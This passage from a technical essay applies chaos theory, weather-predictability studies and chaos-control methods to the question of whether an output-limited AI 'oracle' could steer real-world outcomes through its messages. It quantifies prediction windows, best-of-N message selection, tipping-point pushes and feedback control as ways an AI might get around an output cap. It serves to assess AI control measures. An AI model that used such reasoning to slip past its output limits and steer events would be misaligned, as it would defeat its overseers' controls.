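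In the pinball formula, enough precision can extend the horizon to any length. In 1969 Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to argue that no amount of precision could do this for the weather (described in Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019, *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*). Because errors double faster in smaller motions, measuring ever finer detail extends the forecast by less and less.

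Whether the gains add up to a finite horizon depends on how the wind's kinetic energy is divided among motions of different sizes. Let k be the wavenumber, which doubles when the size halves, and suppose that the energy falls off as k^(−p). In the standard theory of turbulence, the time an error needs to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large is then roughly proportional to k^(−(3−p)/2). If p is 5/3, each halving in size multiplies this time by about 0.63. Writing τ for the time the error needs at the largest scale, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches the largest ones after

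T ≈ τ × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) ≈ 2.7 × τ.

For example, if τ is five days, the horizon is about 13.5 days, however small the initial error. Halving the width of a 5,000 km weather system ten times gives about 5 km. Someone who already knew every motion larger than that perfectly could extend the forecast by only about three hours by measuring everything smaller. If p is 3 or more, the successive times don't shrink, so their sum, and therefore the horizon, has no limit.

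Zhang and colleagues say there is growing evidence that errors in motions smaller than the main weather systems behave as they do when p is 5/3, but that it is still unclear how the turbulence models relate to the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite critics who consider Lorenz's 1969 model unsuitable for estimating the actual limit because it omits dissipation and the process that drives midlatitude storms. They trace the familiar two-week figure to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, which extrapolated from a five-day doubling time in an early global model.

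More detailed simulations have since supported a similar figure by a different route. In these simulations, as Selz and Craig (2026) summarize in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, a tiny disturbance grows first where air is rising and forming clouds, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds are in completely different places. Gravity waves, which are ripples in the air's density layers, then carry the differences outwards. The differences keep growing in scale, and after about two weeks they have altered even the largest weather patterns on the planet. Today's forecasts skip the early stages because their starting errors are already large. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the rapid growth from small scales becomes the main limit only once starting errors fall to about 10 per cent of their present size.

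Zhang and colleagues tested what such a reduction would achieve. They used the 9-km global model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) to run ten slightly different 20-day forecasts from each of six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. In one set, the differences between starting states matched present-day uncertainty, and in the other they were a tenth as large. They also used a US model with a 3-km grid, but had only enough computing power for one pair of forecasts.

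One case was a cold spell that hit northern Europe in early January 2016. The main 15-day forecast, starting on 24 December, missed it. A second forecast, starting from one of the very slightly altered states, predicted slightly above-normal temperatures for northern Europe and extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures were in fact normal or slightly warm. By day 15, each of the altered forecasts was almost indistinguishable from a random sample of weather for the time of year.

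Zhang and colleagues conclude that useful forecasts of midlatitude weather now reach about ten days ahead, and that a tenfold reduction in the starting error would add up to five more. A tenfold reduction is 3.3 halvings, so each halving adds at most 1.5 days, half of what Lorenz's estimate in *Predictability* would suggest. Zhang's team expects much less improvement for small-scale events such as thunderstorms. By the same measure, useful forecasts reached seven days 30 years earlier, so satellites, faster computers and better methods had added three days in that time. Forecasts of Atlantic hurricane tracks improved more, and the average error of five-day forecasts in 2016 was smaller than that of two-day forecasts in 1990.

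Žagar and Szunyogh criticized the study's methods and questioned its treatment of model error. Sun and colleagues replied in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) that model error does not affect the intrinsic limit, which is how far ahead one could forecast with a nearly perfect model and a nearly perfect starting state. That is a fair answer, but it makes the limit a property of simulated atmospheres, which applies to the real atmosphere only as far as the simulations resemble it. Vonich and Hakim cite other simulations with somewhat longer horizons, in which errors level off after 17 days in the midlatitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

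### A month of skill, in hindsight

Most machine-learning weather models contain no equations of motion. Their developers train a neural network on about 40 years of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead, then feed each prediction back in to make a longer forecast. The training record usually comes from ERA5, a reanalysis that combines observations with a physics-based model. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) report in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* that the trained networks run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional models. This speed would matter to an AI system choosing its output, because comparing 1,024 possible messages takes at least 1,024 forecasts.

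Vonich and Hakim studied the forecast horizon using GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind. They started a forecast from the ERA5 record of the atmosphere on a given day and compared it with the weather that followed. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how each number in the starting state affected the error, adjust the numbers slightly and run the forecast again. They repeated this many times, fitting two days of weather at first and then gradually longer periods.

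For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments reduced the average squared error at ten days by 86 per cent. The smallest reduction was 77 per cent. In 61 cases, the adjustments were fitted to 32 days of weather using more precise arithmetic. The resulting forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and were measurably better than the unadjusted ones until day 33.

None of these were forecasts in the ordinary sense, because finding each starting state required a record of the weather it was supposed to predict. In the doubling map, for example, someone who records which half of the interval x is in at each of 30 steps has recorded the first 30 binary digits of its starting value. Running the map from those digits reproduces all 30 observations, even if the best instrument could have read only ten digits at the start, but it gives no information about what x will do next.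 *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, a 2026 paper on the mathematics of AI forecasting, overlooks this distinction when it describes the GraphCast result as extending skilful prediction to more than 33 days.

Vonich and Hakim claim that such states exist but acknowledge that nobody knows how to find them in real time. Even their existence would be surprising if Lorenz was right. GraphCast's grid is too coarse to include individual storm clouds, so if errors from small motions always overwhelm the large-scale pattern within two weeks, no starting state should keep the model close to the real atmosphere for a month. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather. The adjusted states also contain only about 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the month of weather they reproduce, although this is weaker evidence than it sounds because weather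 data are so repetitive.

The adjustments might instead have compensated for GraphCast's own flaws. When Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted states into another machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Part of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather accepts only some of the adjusted data.

Their follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), weakens the original interpretation further. They left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself, again fitting it to weather that had already happened. Across 36 starting dates, this reduced the error over ten days by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent from adjusting the starting state. A correction with only 1,536 adjustable numbers, about 0.004 per cent of the size of the model,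 removed 71 per cent of the error on day ten. Fitting a separate correction for each day raised the overall reduction to 87 per cent.

Vonich and Hakim also tried accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Under this rule, changing the starting state alone improved GraphCast's forecasts by 31 per cent, down from 79, and Pangu-Weather's by 21 per cent, up from 14. Much of the original gain had therefore been specific to GraphCast. They now say they are uncertain whether the 30-day result is evidence of a longer intrinsic limit, and they leave open where meaningful fitting ends and overfitting begins.

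### The missing butterfly effect

The learned models are also poor guides to the horizon. When Selz and Craig tested Pangu-Weather in 2023, tiny differences between starting states grew far too slowly. In 2026, they compared six machine-learning models with a physics-based one, shrinking the differences to a thousandth of present-day uncertainty. None of the six reproduced the physical process by which such differences grow. Some showed no rapid early growth and no sign of a finite horizon. In the others, rapid growth came from numerical noise, and in some of those it depended on the type of processor that ran the program.

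Chen and colleagues found a related weakness in four newer models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts. The differences between forecasts spread to larger scales as they should, but the models were poor at reproducing the fast initial growth at small scales. Both studies used a single starting date in June 2021. The learned models do much better when the starting differences are as large as today's measurement errors. Selz and Craig (2024) reported in a conference abstract, which has the same title as their later paper, that the models then broadly agree with the physics-based one.

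Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a simple chaotic system. Their version has 8 slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of identical design on different selections of the data. Networks trained only on the slow variables at widely spaced times forecast those variables well but showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the data showed something close to it, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

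The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The one-hour version showed rapid error growth resembling the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only two days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that coarse training data help a network learn the average influence of small motions without learning how quickly they amplify errors. A strong world model might therefore forecast large-scale weather better by leaving out detail. But 9.3 days is still no longer than the roughly ten days that Zhang and colleagues gave for the ECMWF model by the same measure.

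For an AI system choosing between messages, the missing effect is a more serious problem than an ordinary loss of accuracy, because the physical difference between saying "yes" and saying "no" is tiny at first, and the learned models fail on tiny differences. In the Lorenz 96 tests, differences in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly in the coarsely trained network than in the true system. An AI system that relied on such a network would expect the consequences of its message to develop slowly and remain predictable long after the real ones had become unpredictable. It could therefore badly overestimate its ability to steer the weather, even if it was very good at forecasting it.

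### Longer horizons, and what outlasts them

The orbits of the planets are chaotic too, but on a much longer timescale. In the inner solar system, a small difference takes roughly five million years to grow by a factor of e. If Earth's position were wrong by one kilometre today, the error would take about 94 million years to reach the distance between Earth and the Sun. A small push on a planet would likewise take tens of millions of years to make a large difference to its position. People fall somewhere between planets and pinballs. Neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody has measured a comparable prediction horizon for human behaviour.

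| System | Starting error | Approximate horizon | Gain from a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heninger's pinball | Width of an atom | 12 bounces | 1.4 bounces |
| Midlatitude weather | Present-day uncertainty | 10 days | Up to 5 days |
| Earth's position in its orbit | 1 km | 94 million years | 12 million years |

Some things remain predictable beyond the horizon. Nobody can forecast where on its orbit Earth will be in 200 million years, but its average distance from the Sun will almost certainly be close to today's. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, forecasts that disagreed about a cold spell in Europe still showed the broad areas of low pressure that usually lie over the North Atlantic and North Pacific in winter. Slowly changing conditions also help with prediction. Ocean temperature changes much more gradually than wind, so it can make a wet or dry season more likely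 months ahead, even when the weather on a given day is unknowable.

An AI system could use this kind of knowledge to recommend a sea wall for a coast that hurricanes will eventually hit, but not to choose a small action, such as a sneeze, that would prevent a particular hurricane.

Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics themselves can be unpredictable. In some chaotic systems, the statistics drift chaotically too. Other systems are multistable, meaning they can settle into any of several lasting patterns of behaviour, depending on how they start. If such a system is close to the boundary between two patterns, a very small push could determine its statistics for a long time. But choosing the right push would require knowing where the system was relative to the boundary, to a precision finer than the size of the push.

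## When a single message can be aimed

To determine whether an AI system can aim a one-shot message through chaos, we can similarly compare the message's first physical effect, a, with the error in the world model at that moment, δ.

### The window

For a one-shot output, the growth law gives two times. The message has changed the future as much as the system allows after a time

t₁ = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/a),

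and the forecast becomes useless after a time

t₂ = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ).

If t₂ is later than t₁, there is a window between them. During the window, the futures that follow from different messages differ completely, yet the AI system could have told in advance which message leads to which. Subtracting gives its length,

t₂ − t₁ = (1/λ) × ln(a/δ).

The system size Δ cancels out. If δ is smaller than a, the length is positive. If δ is larger, the logarithm is negative, which means the forecast fails before the message has had its full effect.

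For example, suppose errors double every two days, which is within the 1.5 to 2.3 days that *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* estimates for machine-learning weather models. If a is 1/1,024 of Δ, the message needs ten doublings, or 20 days, to change the weather completely. If δ is an eighth of a, the forecast lasts three doublings longer, until day 26, so the window is six days long. If δ is eight times a, the forecast fails on day 14, six days before the message has had its full effect, so there is no window.

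A larger λ makes the window open sooner and close sooner. With a doubling time of one day, the window would run from day 10 to day 13. For Earth's position in its orbit, the same eightfold advantage would last about ten million years. λ affects how long a window lasts, but whether one exists depends on a/δ, so an eightfold disadvantage leaves no window at any λ. The same rule holds for the doubling map, where a system that flips the 20th digit of x can aim the flip only if it knows x to that digit.

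This simple model makes three assumptions that do not hold in the atmosphere: differences grow at the same rate whatever their size, no new noise enters after the message, and the message and the error push the system in the same direction.

### Uneven growth

Without the assumption of a single growth rate, the window is still the time that a difference needs to grow from δ to a. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, describe growth that depends on size with the finite-size Lyapunov exponent, λ(s). To measure it, they take a difference of size s, find the average time it needs to grow by a fixed factor r, and divide ln r by that time. The window then becomes

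∫ ds / (s × λ(s)), taken from δ to a.

In turbulent air, λ(s) is large and constant when the velocity difference s is smaller than the speed of the smallest eddies. For larger differences, it falls as 1/s², and the window is roughly T₀ × (a² − δ²)/U₀², where U₀ is the speed of the largest eddies and T₀ is the time they take to turn over. If T₀ is five days and a is 1 per cent of U₀, the window lasts at most about 43 seconds, however small δ is within this range.

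Reducing δ below that range hardly extends the forecast, because such small errors grow so fast. For a wind of 10 metres per second and eddies a kilometre across, extending it by one turnover of the largest eddies would require dividing δ by a number with more than 13,000 digits.

*An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* points out that large errors grow slowly, at the pace of large motions, so a forecast of broad weather patterns can stay accurate for longer than the Lyapunov exponent suggests. This helps an AI system forecast the weather but not aim a message at it, because the effects of a message start small and must first pass through the stage in which errors grow quickly.

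Weather models show the same pattern. In the two physics-based models that Hassanzadeh and colleagues examined, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, while larger ones grew at a steadier exponential rate. If a difference grows a thousandfold in two days, an eightfold advantage lasts only about 14 hours. In the adjusted forecasts of Vonich and Hakim, the measured error doubled in about a day at first, but its doubling time was 5.8 days between day 2.5 and day 14. They caution that the slower figure is not the atmosphere's doubling time, because it mixes errors in the model with errors in the starting state.

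How fast errors grow also depends on the weather at the time, according to *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions* (2017). An AI system that can choose when to answer might wait until errors are growing slowly. This would only lengthen a window that a/δ already allows, and the choice of moment would count towards the system's output bits.

### Noise after the message

In the simple model, a small enough δ makes the window arbitrarily long. Fresh noise prevents this, because the message has to outweigh that noise too.

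Even the random motion of molecules may be enough. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, simulated thermal noise in a shell model, a simplified set of equations that keeps a single velocity for each size of eddy. They repeated the simulation from an identical starting state, changing only the noise. The runs first diverged in the smallest eddies, and the differences then spread to larger ones. For eddies larger than about 10 cm, the time until the noise had randomized them was

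t = 3.4 × ℓ^(2/3) / E^(1/3),

where ℓ is the size of the eddy and E is the rate at which the turbulence dissipates energy, per kilogram of air. With the value that Bandak and colleagues use for the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, this gives about 2 seconds for eddies 10 cm across, 10 seconds for a metre and 17 minutes for a kilometre.

The strength of the noise does not appear in the formula. Reducing the noise would slightly delay the early stages but hardly change the time the differences take to reach large eddies. If real air behaves this way, an AI system that knew the velocity of every gust at the start would still lose track of the metre-wide ones within seconds. We don't yet know whether it does, because no computer can simulate the full equations at realistic levels of turbulence. Valadão and colleagues used a similar shell model, so their agreement with Bandak's team doesn't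 establish that real air behaves this way.

### Pushes that shrink first

A small push grows at the rate λ only after it lines up with the direction in which the system stretches differences fastest. Until then it can shrink. Valadão and colleagues tested this by disturbing eddies so small that viscosity, the internal friction of the fluid, damps them. The disturbance typically shrank by several orders of magnitude before it began to grow. When they included thermal noise, the disturbance shrank only to the size of the differences the noise was already producing.

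They conclude that a literal butterfly effect is possible in theory, but that the initial decay can make the disturbance indistinguishable from thermal noise. The a in the window formula is therefore only the part of the message's first effect that survives the decay and points in a growing direction. The disturbances from switching transistors inside an oracle's box might decay almost entirely at this stage.

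The same reasoning applies to δ, and here it can help the AI system. The world model needs precision only in directions where errors grow and affect the target, because errors that die away do no harm. Finding these directions is itself a forecasting problem, since they change with the weather.

### Choosing the best of N forecasts

An AI system without a window may still be able to steer somewhat. Suppose that "yes" would put a storm 10 km further east than "no", and that the forecast of the storm's position for each answer is wrong by 80 km. The AI system can't tell which answer would make the storm hit a particular town, but it may know that "yes" moves the storm east, because most of the 80 km error is common to both forecasts.

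The value of such partial knowledge can be estimated if the outcome is a single number, such as the rainfall in a city on a certain date. Suppose the AI system can send N different messages, and that the outcomes they lead to are scattered around an average in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It forecasts the outcome of each and sends the message with the highest forecast. Let ρ be the correlation between forecast and actual outcomes across the messages. The expected gain over a randomly picked message is then

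gain ≈ ρ × σ × m(N),

where m(N) is the expected highest value among N random draws from a standard normal distribution. A lemma in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020), a paper on search algorithms, gives the general form of this result and credits it to the statisticians David and Galambos.

The forecast skill ρ measures how well the AI system can tell its messages apart, not how well it can forecast the weather. A model might predict next week's rainfall accurately and still have a ρ of zero, if it cannot predict at all how the rain after a "yes" would differ from the rain after a "no". This could easily be true of the machine-learning weather models that fail to reproduce the butterfly effect.

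The gain rises slowly with the number of output bits. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, studied a similar choice, in which a program generates N answers from a language model and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. He proved that the average improvement in the score is at most

σ × √(2 × (ln N − (N − 1)/N)),

provided that extreme scores are no more common than in a bell curve. Since ln N is proportional to the number of bits, the limit grows roughly as the square root of the bits, and four times as many bits about double it.

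| Output bits | Messages, N | m(N) | Mroueh's limit, divided by σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

According to Mroueh, a better selection method cannot improve on the square root, but more frequent extreme outcomes can. Storm damage might be such a case, because a few rare storms cause much of it.

The square root is consistent with the rule that each extra bit can double the probability of a target, because outcomes on a bell curve become rare so quickly with distance from the average. Ten bits can make a one-in-a-thousand outcome likely, but that outcome is only about three standard deviations from the average. To put the calculation in terms of bits of steering, suppose that the target is any outcome in the top 1/1,024 of the bell curve and that the AI system has 1,024 messages.

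| Forecast skill, ρ | Approximate probability of the target | Bits of steering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 9.3 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 |

Even a mediocre forecast allows substantial steering. A forecast with a correlation of 0.5 makes the target almost 50 times as likely as it is under random messages.

However, a system that takes its forecasts at face value will overestimate how well its chosen message will do, because the message with the highest forecast usually ranks first partly through forecast error in its favor. If ρ is 0.5 and the forecasts are as widely scattered as the outcomes, the best of 1,024 messages appears to be 3.2 standard deviations above average, but on average turns out to be only 1.6 above. Mroueh derives a similar loss for language models, where errors in the scoring model reduce the improvement in the quality people actually want.

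### The best delay

Both σ and ρ depend on the time between the message and the target date. On the first day, the AI system can forecast well, but all its messages lead to nearly the same weather, so σ is close to zero. After several months, the messages lead to completely different weather, but ρ is close to zero. The gain must therefore peak in between.

To see where, return to the example with a two-day doubling time. Measure σ as a fraction of the spread in ordinary weather for the season. Let s = a × e^(λt)/Δ be the size of the message's effect relative to the system, and let u = δ × e^(λt)/Δ be the same for the error. Two simple curves with the right general shape are

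σ = s/√(1 + s²) and ρ = 1/(1 + u²).

The first grows exponentially and levels off at 1, while the second starts near 1 and falls to one half at the prediction horizon. Real curves would differ in detail.

| Days after the message | σ | ρ × σ if δ = a/8 | ρ × σ if δ = 8a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 14 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 18 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 22 | 0.89 | 0.84 | less than 0.01 |
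| 26 | 0.99 | 0.50 | less than 0.01 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.06 | less than 0.01 |

With the smaller error, the gain peaks around day 22, inside the window. Ten output bits then move the expected outcome by about 2.7 standard deviations. With the larger error, the gain peaks on day 14, when the forecast is failing and the message has had only an eighth of its full effect. The same ten bits then move the expected outcome by 0.2 standard deviations.

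When a is much smaller than δ, the peak gain falls in proportion to a/δ. The gain rises only with the square root of the number of bits, so extra output does little to make up for poor precision. In the example, an AI system with the larger error would need well over a thousand bits to match what the other achieves with ten, even if the bell curve held that far out. Adding a few bits to the cap therefore raises the peak gain much less than giving the system much better measurements does.

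The example favors the system with the larger error, because it assumes that the world model correctly tracks the small difference between two messages' effects until the horizon. In the atmosphere, this difference first passes through clouds and gusts that the model mispredicts within hours. The model may then be wrong about which way a message shifts the storm, even while its forecast of the storm itself is still good.

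### A push near a tipping point

Some systems need only a short forecast because they are about to settle into one of several lasting states. In *Controlling systems that drift through a tipping point*, Nishikawa and Ott (2014) looked for the smallest single push that could determine which state such a system ends in.

One simulated system is described by a single number x, which a fixed rule updates at each step. A slowly drifting parameter eventually destroys the stable state that x has been following. Afterwards x settles near either 0.496, treated as the desirable outcome, or 0.959, treated as the undesirable one. The starting positions that lead to each outcome form interleaved stripes, some of them extremely narrow. Without noise, an arbitrarily small push could therefore move x from one kind of stripe into the other.

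Nishikawa and Ott added random noise at every step and selected runs that were heading for the undesirable state. They then searched for the smallest single push that would give the desirable state at least a 90 per cent chance. At the best moment, this push was only 3.3 to 9.8 times the amplitude of the noise, depending on the noise level. A push much smaller than the noise would be unreliable, because it could reach only stripes so narrow that the noise would soon knock x out of them. This agrees with the window criterion if the noise is treated as δ.

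The timing of the push also mattered. A push before the tipping point was ineffective because the stripes there were so fine that noise determined the outcome anyway. Soon after the tipping point the stripes were still too narrow, and much later x was deep inside a wide undesirable stripe that only a large push could cross. For some noise levels, this left a short period, starting a little after the tipping point, when a small push was enough, which Nishikawa and Ott call a "window of opportunity".

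The result lasts, unlike in ordinary weather, and this is the important difference for an output limit. Once x is close to the desirable state, the system's own motion cancels small disturbances, so the AI system needs no further output to keep x there. A single message can then have a permanent effect that its sender chose, and it may need very few bits. The parameter in this example drifts for 226 steps, so choosing the moment takes just under eight bits, and choosing the size and direction of the push takes a few more.

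However, Nishikawa and Ott tested a system with only one variable, and gave the controller the exact equations and the exact value of x. They expect the method to work in larger systems, and mention power grids, food webs and the climate as possible applications. They acknowledge that it requires an accurate model, which does not yet exist for the climate. The push also has to be larger than the noise, and the noise in a planet's climate is large compared with any direct effect a short message could have.

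### An answer spoken aloud

The sneeze in the forum story diverted a hurricane by moving air. A person who reads an oracle's answer aloud also moves air, and different words move it differently. We can therefore estimate *a* for a one-bit answer that acts only through air currents, ignoring what the listener does with the answer.

Normal speech releases about 150 millilitres of air per second, according to measurements of 12 English speakers in *Aerosols, airflow, and more*. In *Schlieren imaging and video classification of alphabet pronunciations*, cameras that make air currents visible recorded two people saying the letter A. The jets from their mouths lasted 0.2 to 0.4 seconds and reached 20 to 25 cm. One speaker's jet travelled further but spread out less than the other's.

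In *Experimental characterization of speech aerosol dispersion dynamics*, Tan, Silwal and colleagues (2021) used a laser to track the air a volunteer expelled with single syllables. Air from loud syllables beginning with "t" left the mouth about as fast as air from a cough, while air from those beginning with "m" or "s" was about a third as fast. A second and a half after the syllable ended, the plume from a loud "ti" was 1.2 metres away, but background air currents had carried the plumes from "ta" and "taw" backwards and upwards out of view. In the two cases Tan and colleagues show in detail, a cough and "ti", the peak speed became indistinguishable from the background at 1 to 1.6 metres.

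The choice of word changes the first puff of air, but the AI system controls only the word. The puff's details depend on who says the word and how. The word "yes", like the flap of Park's butterfly, covers many slightly different movements of air. Unless the AI system can predict the exact pronunciation, some of the message's first effect is noise.

The remaining effect is tiny compared with any realistic state error. A quarter-second syllable releases about 38 millilitres of air, weighing about 45 milligrams. At 10 metres per second, roughly the speed of a slow cough, that air would carry about 2 millijoules of energy. Suppose the world model's wind speeds are wrong by an average of one metre per second throughout the atmosphere, whose mass is about 5 × 10¹⁸ kg. That error has about 10²¹ times as much energy as the syllable. Since energy is proportional to the square of speed, δ is about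 33 billion times a. The error would have to halve 35 times before there was any window.

This calculation counts errors everywhere on Earth, including many too far away to affect the target in time. Leaving these out would shrink δ, but the AI system would still need to know about every spoken word, footstep and passing car close enough to matter, since each moves at least as much air as the answer does.

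Suppose the AI system had an impossibly good world model that captured everything except thermal noise. The jet from the speaker's mouth initially rearranges eddies about 25 cm across. According to the formula from Bandak and colleagues, thermal noise randomizes outdoor eddies of that size in about four seconds. From then on, the effects of the word and of the noise spread to larger eddies at the same pace, so the word's effects stay at most four seconds ahead, however long both take to reach a storm. Turbulence in a quiet room is weaker, but even if it dissipated energy a thousand times more slowly, the formula would give only 40 seconds.

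An AI system could therefore choose a word whose puff of air would blow out a candle a few centimetres from the speaker's mouth. If the word acts only through air currents, the system could not choose one that would prevent a hurricane weeks later, even though the hurricane may well depend on which word it chose.

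## What changes when the system can observe and correct

An oracle that answers a question every morning and can see what happened the day before doesn't have to foresee the full effect of any one message. Suppose errors double every two days. Over 60 days an error grows about a billionfold, so a single message aimed at day 60 requires extreme precision at the start. If the oracle observes and corrects once a day, an error grows only 1.4-fold between observations. A one-day forecast is then enough, provided the oracle can make a new one every day and send a new message based on it.

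For decades, scientists disagreed about whether such corrections could control chaos. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 2000) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who predicted around 1950 that people would control all unstable processes. The physicist Freeman Dyson replied in his 1985 Gifford Lectures that chaotic motion is generally uncontrollable, because a small disturbance leads only to another chaotic motion. In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method that does much of what von Neumann had hoped for, and experimenters soon confirmed it on a magnetoelastic ribbon, a metal strip whose stiffness depends on a magnetic field.

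### The Ott-Grebogi-Yorke method

A chaotic system never quite repeats itself, but its possible motions include a practically infinite number that do, called unstable periodic orbits. A state exactly on such an orbit would repeat the same cycle forever, while a state slightly off it drifts away. Chaotic motion keeps returning close to every point it can reach, so it eventually passes near any given orbit. The method is to wait for that moment and then keep the state near the orbit by making small changes to a parameter of the system.

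The logistic map, a standard example of chaos, shows the steps. Its rule is

x → r × x × (1 − x),

where r is the parameter that the controller can adjust. At r = 3.7825 the motion is chaotic, but the rule turns x* = 0.7356 back into itself. This makes x* a fixed point, the simplest kind of periodic orbit.

The controller first needs two numbers that describe what happens near x*. A deviation from x* is multiplied by about −1.78 at each step, so it grows and changes sides. Raising r slightly raises the next x by about 0.194 times as much. The controller then leaves the system alone until x happens to come close to x*, and at that point changes r by the amount that should cancel the next deviation:

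δr = (1.78/0.194) × (x − x*) ≈ 9.2 × (x − x*).

If x is 0.7400, for example, the deviation is 0.0044 and would become −0.0079 at the next step without intervention. The controller raises r by 0.040, about 1 per cent, which leaves a deviation of less than 0.0002. Some deviation remains because the formula treats a curve as a straight line, so the controller repeats the correction at every step.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, simulated this case with a slightly weaker response, using a factor of 7 instead of 9.2. Each correction cuts a small deviation to about 42 per cent of its size. They intervened only when x was between 0.725 and 0.745, so r never changed by more than 2 per cent. The control held x near the fixed point for 100 steps, and the chaos returned as soon as they switched it off.

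Dubé and Després compare the task in a system with two variables to bringing a ball bearing to rest on a saddle. The ball rolls towards the centre along the length of the saddle and away from it over the sides. The controller only has to shift the saddle slightly so that the ball lies on the line leading inwards, and the ball then rolls to the centre by itself. The controller therefore needs to correct deviations only in the directions in which they grow.

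The method can work without a strong world model. In its simplest version, an experimenter who doesn't know the laws behind the motion can adjust the factor that multiplies the deviation until the motion settles down. So feedback can replace much of the forecasting ability that a one-shot output would require.

The smaller the controller's force, the longer it has to wait to use it. If it can change r only a tenth as much, it has to wait until x comes ten times closer to x*, which takes about ten times as long in a one-variable system and usually longer in a system with more variables. The controller also has fewer outcomes to choose from, because small nudges can hold a system only to motions close to its natural ones.

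### Reaching a chosen state sooner

Targeting can shorten the wait. The controller directs the system towards a chosen state with small pushes, which chaos amplifies. In the doubling map, x falls by chance into a given interval of width 1/1,024 about once every 1,024 steps. The ten-bit message described earlier changes x by less than two millionths and puts it in that interval after 19 steps.

Yang (2010), in *Targetability of chaotic sets with small parameter perturbations*, proved that in an idealised class of chaotic systems, some sequence of parameter changes takes the state from any point near the chaotic motion to any other, however small the permitted changes are. The main condition is that the changes, combined with the system's own motion, can move the state in every direction. The controller can make these changes only when the state is in small regions around a finite number of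 periodic orbits.

Yang's proof assumes exactly known laws and no noise, and it doesn't establish how long the journey takes. In a noisy system, a controller would have to check the system's position and correct its course along the way, because the noise grows as fast as the effect of the controller's pushes.

A controller can use targeting to reach a state and the Ott-Grebogi-Yorke method to stay there, but both require output. In the doubling map, a system limited to 30 bits in total would use ten to reach the interval and then one per step to stay near a chosen orbit, so it would have to stop correcting 20 steps after it arrived.

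### What the controller has to learn

Feedback works only if the observations contain enough information. In an earlier paper, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, expressed this requirement in terms of entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −sum over x of p(x) × log₂ p(x).

A system that is equally likely to be in any of 16 states has an entropy of four bits. If X is the state before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards and C the controller's choice of action, then

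H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

The left side is the entropy that the controller removes. ΔH_open is the most entropy that a blind controller, one that doesn't observe the state, could remove from any starting distribution. I(X; C) is the mutual information, the number of bits about the state that the controller has gathered and used in its choice. Each bit of this information therefore lets the controller remove at most one bit of entropy beyond ΔH_open.

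The proof in their later paper treats a controller that has made an observation as a blind controller that starts from a narrower range of states. The observation reduces the uncertainty by I(X; C) on average, and the action that follows can reduce it further by at most ΔH_open. Someone who didn't see the observation can't be less uncertain about the result than someone who did, so the total reduction is at most I(X; C) + ΔH_open for both of them.

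Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the bound with the same setup as Wentworth's XOR example. The controller can remove one bit of entropy if it observes the random bit, but none if it doesn't. If the sensor is wrong 11 per cent of the time, the controller can remove only half a bit.

In a chaotic map, a controller without a sensor can't stop uncertainty from growing. Each step stretches a small interval of possible states by a factor of e^λ on average, which adds λ/ln 2 bits of entropy. To keep the uncertainty constant, a sensor must therefore supply at least λ/ln 2 bits per step. For the logistic map at r = 3.7825, λ is 0.409 per step, so the minimum is 0.59 bits. Equivalently, the controller can't confine x to an interval less than about 1.5 times as wide as the smallest division on its sensor.

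Touchette and Lloyd checked this by simulating about 10,000 controlled trajectories near each of four fixed points. The controller came close to the limit when its sensor reported x to the nearest division. When they gave the sensor random errors instead, x varied considerably more than the minimum, as if λ were larger.

These results limit what a controller can do with poor observations. An AI system with good sensors could meet their requirements and still have a tight output cap, so the cap needs a separate calculation.

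### The minimum output rate

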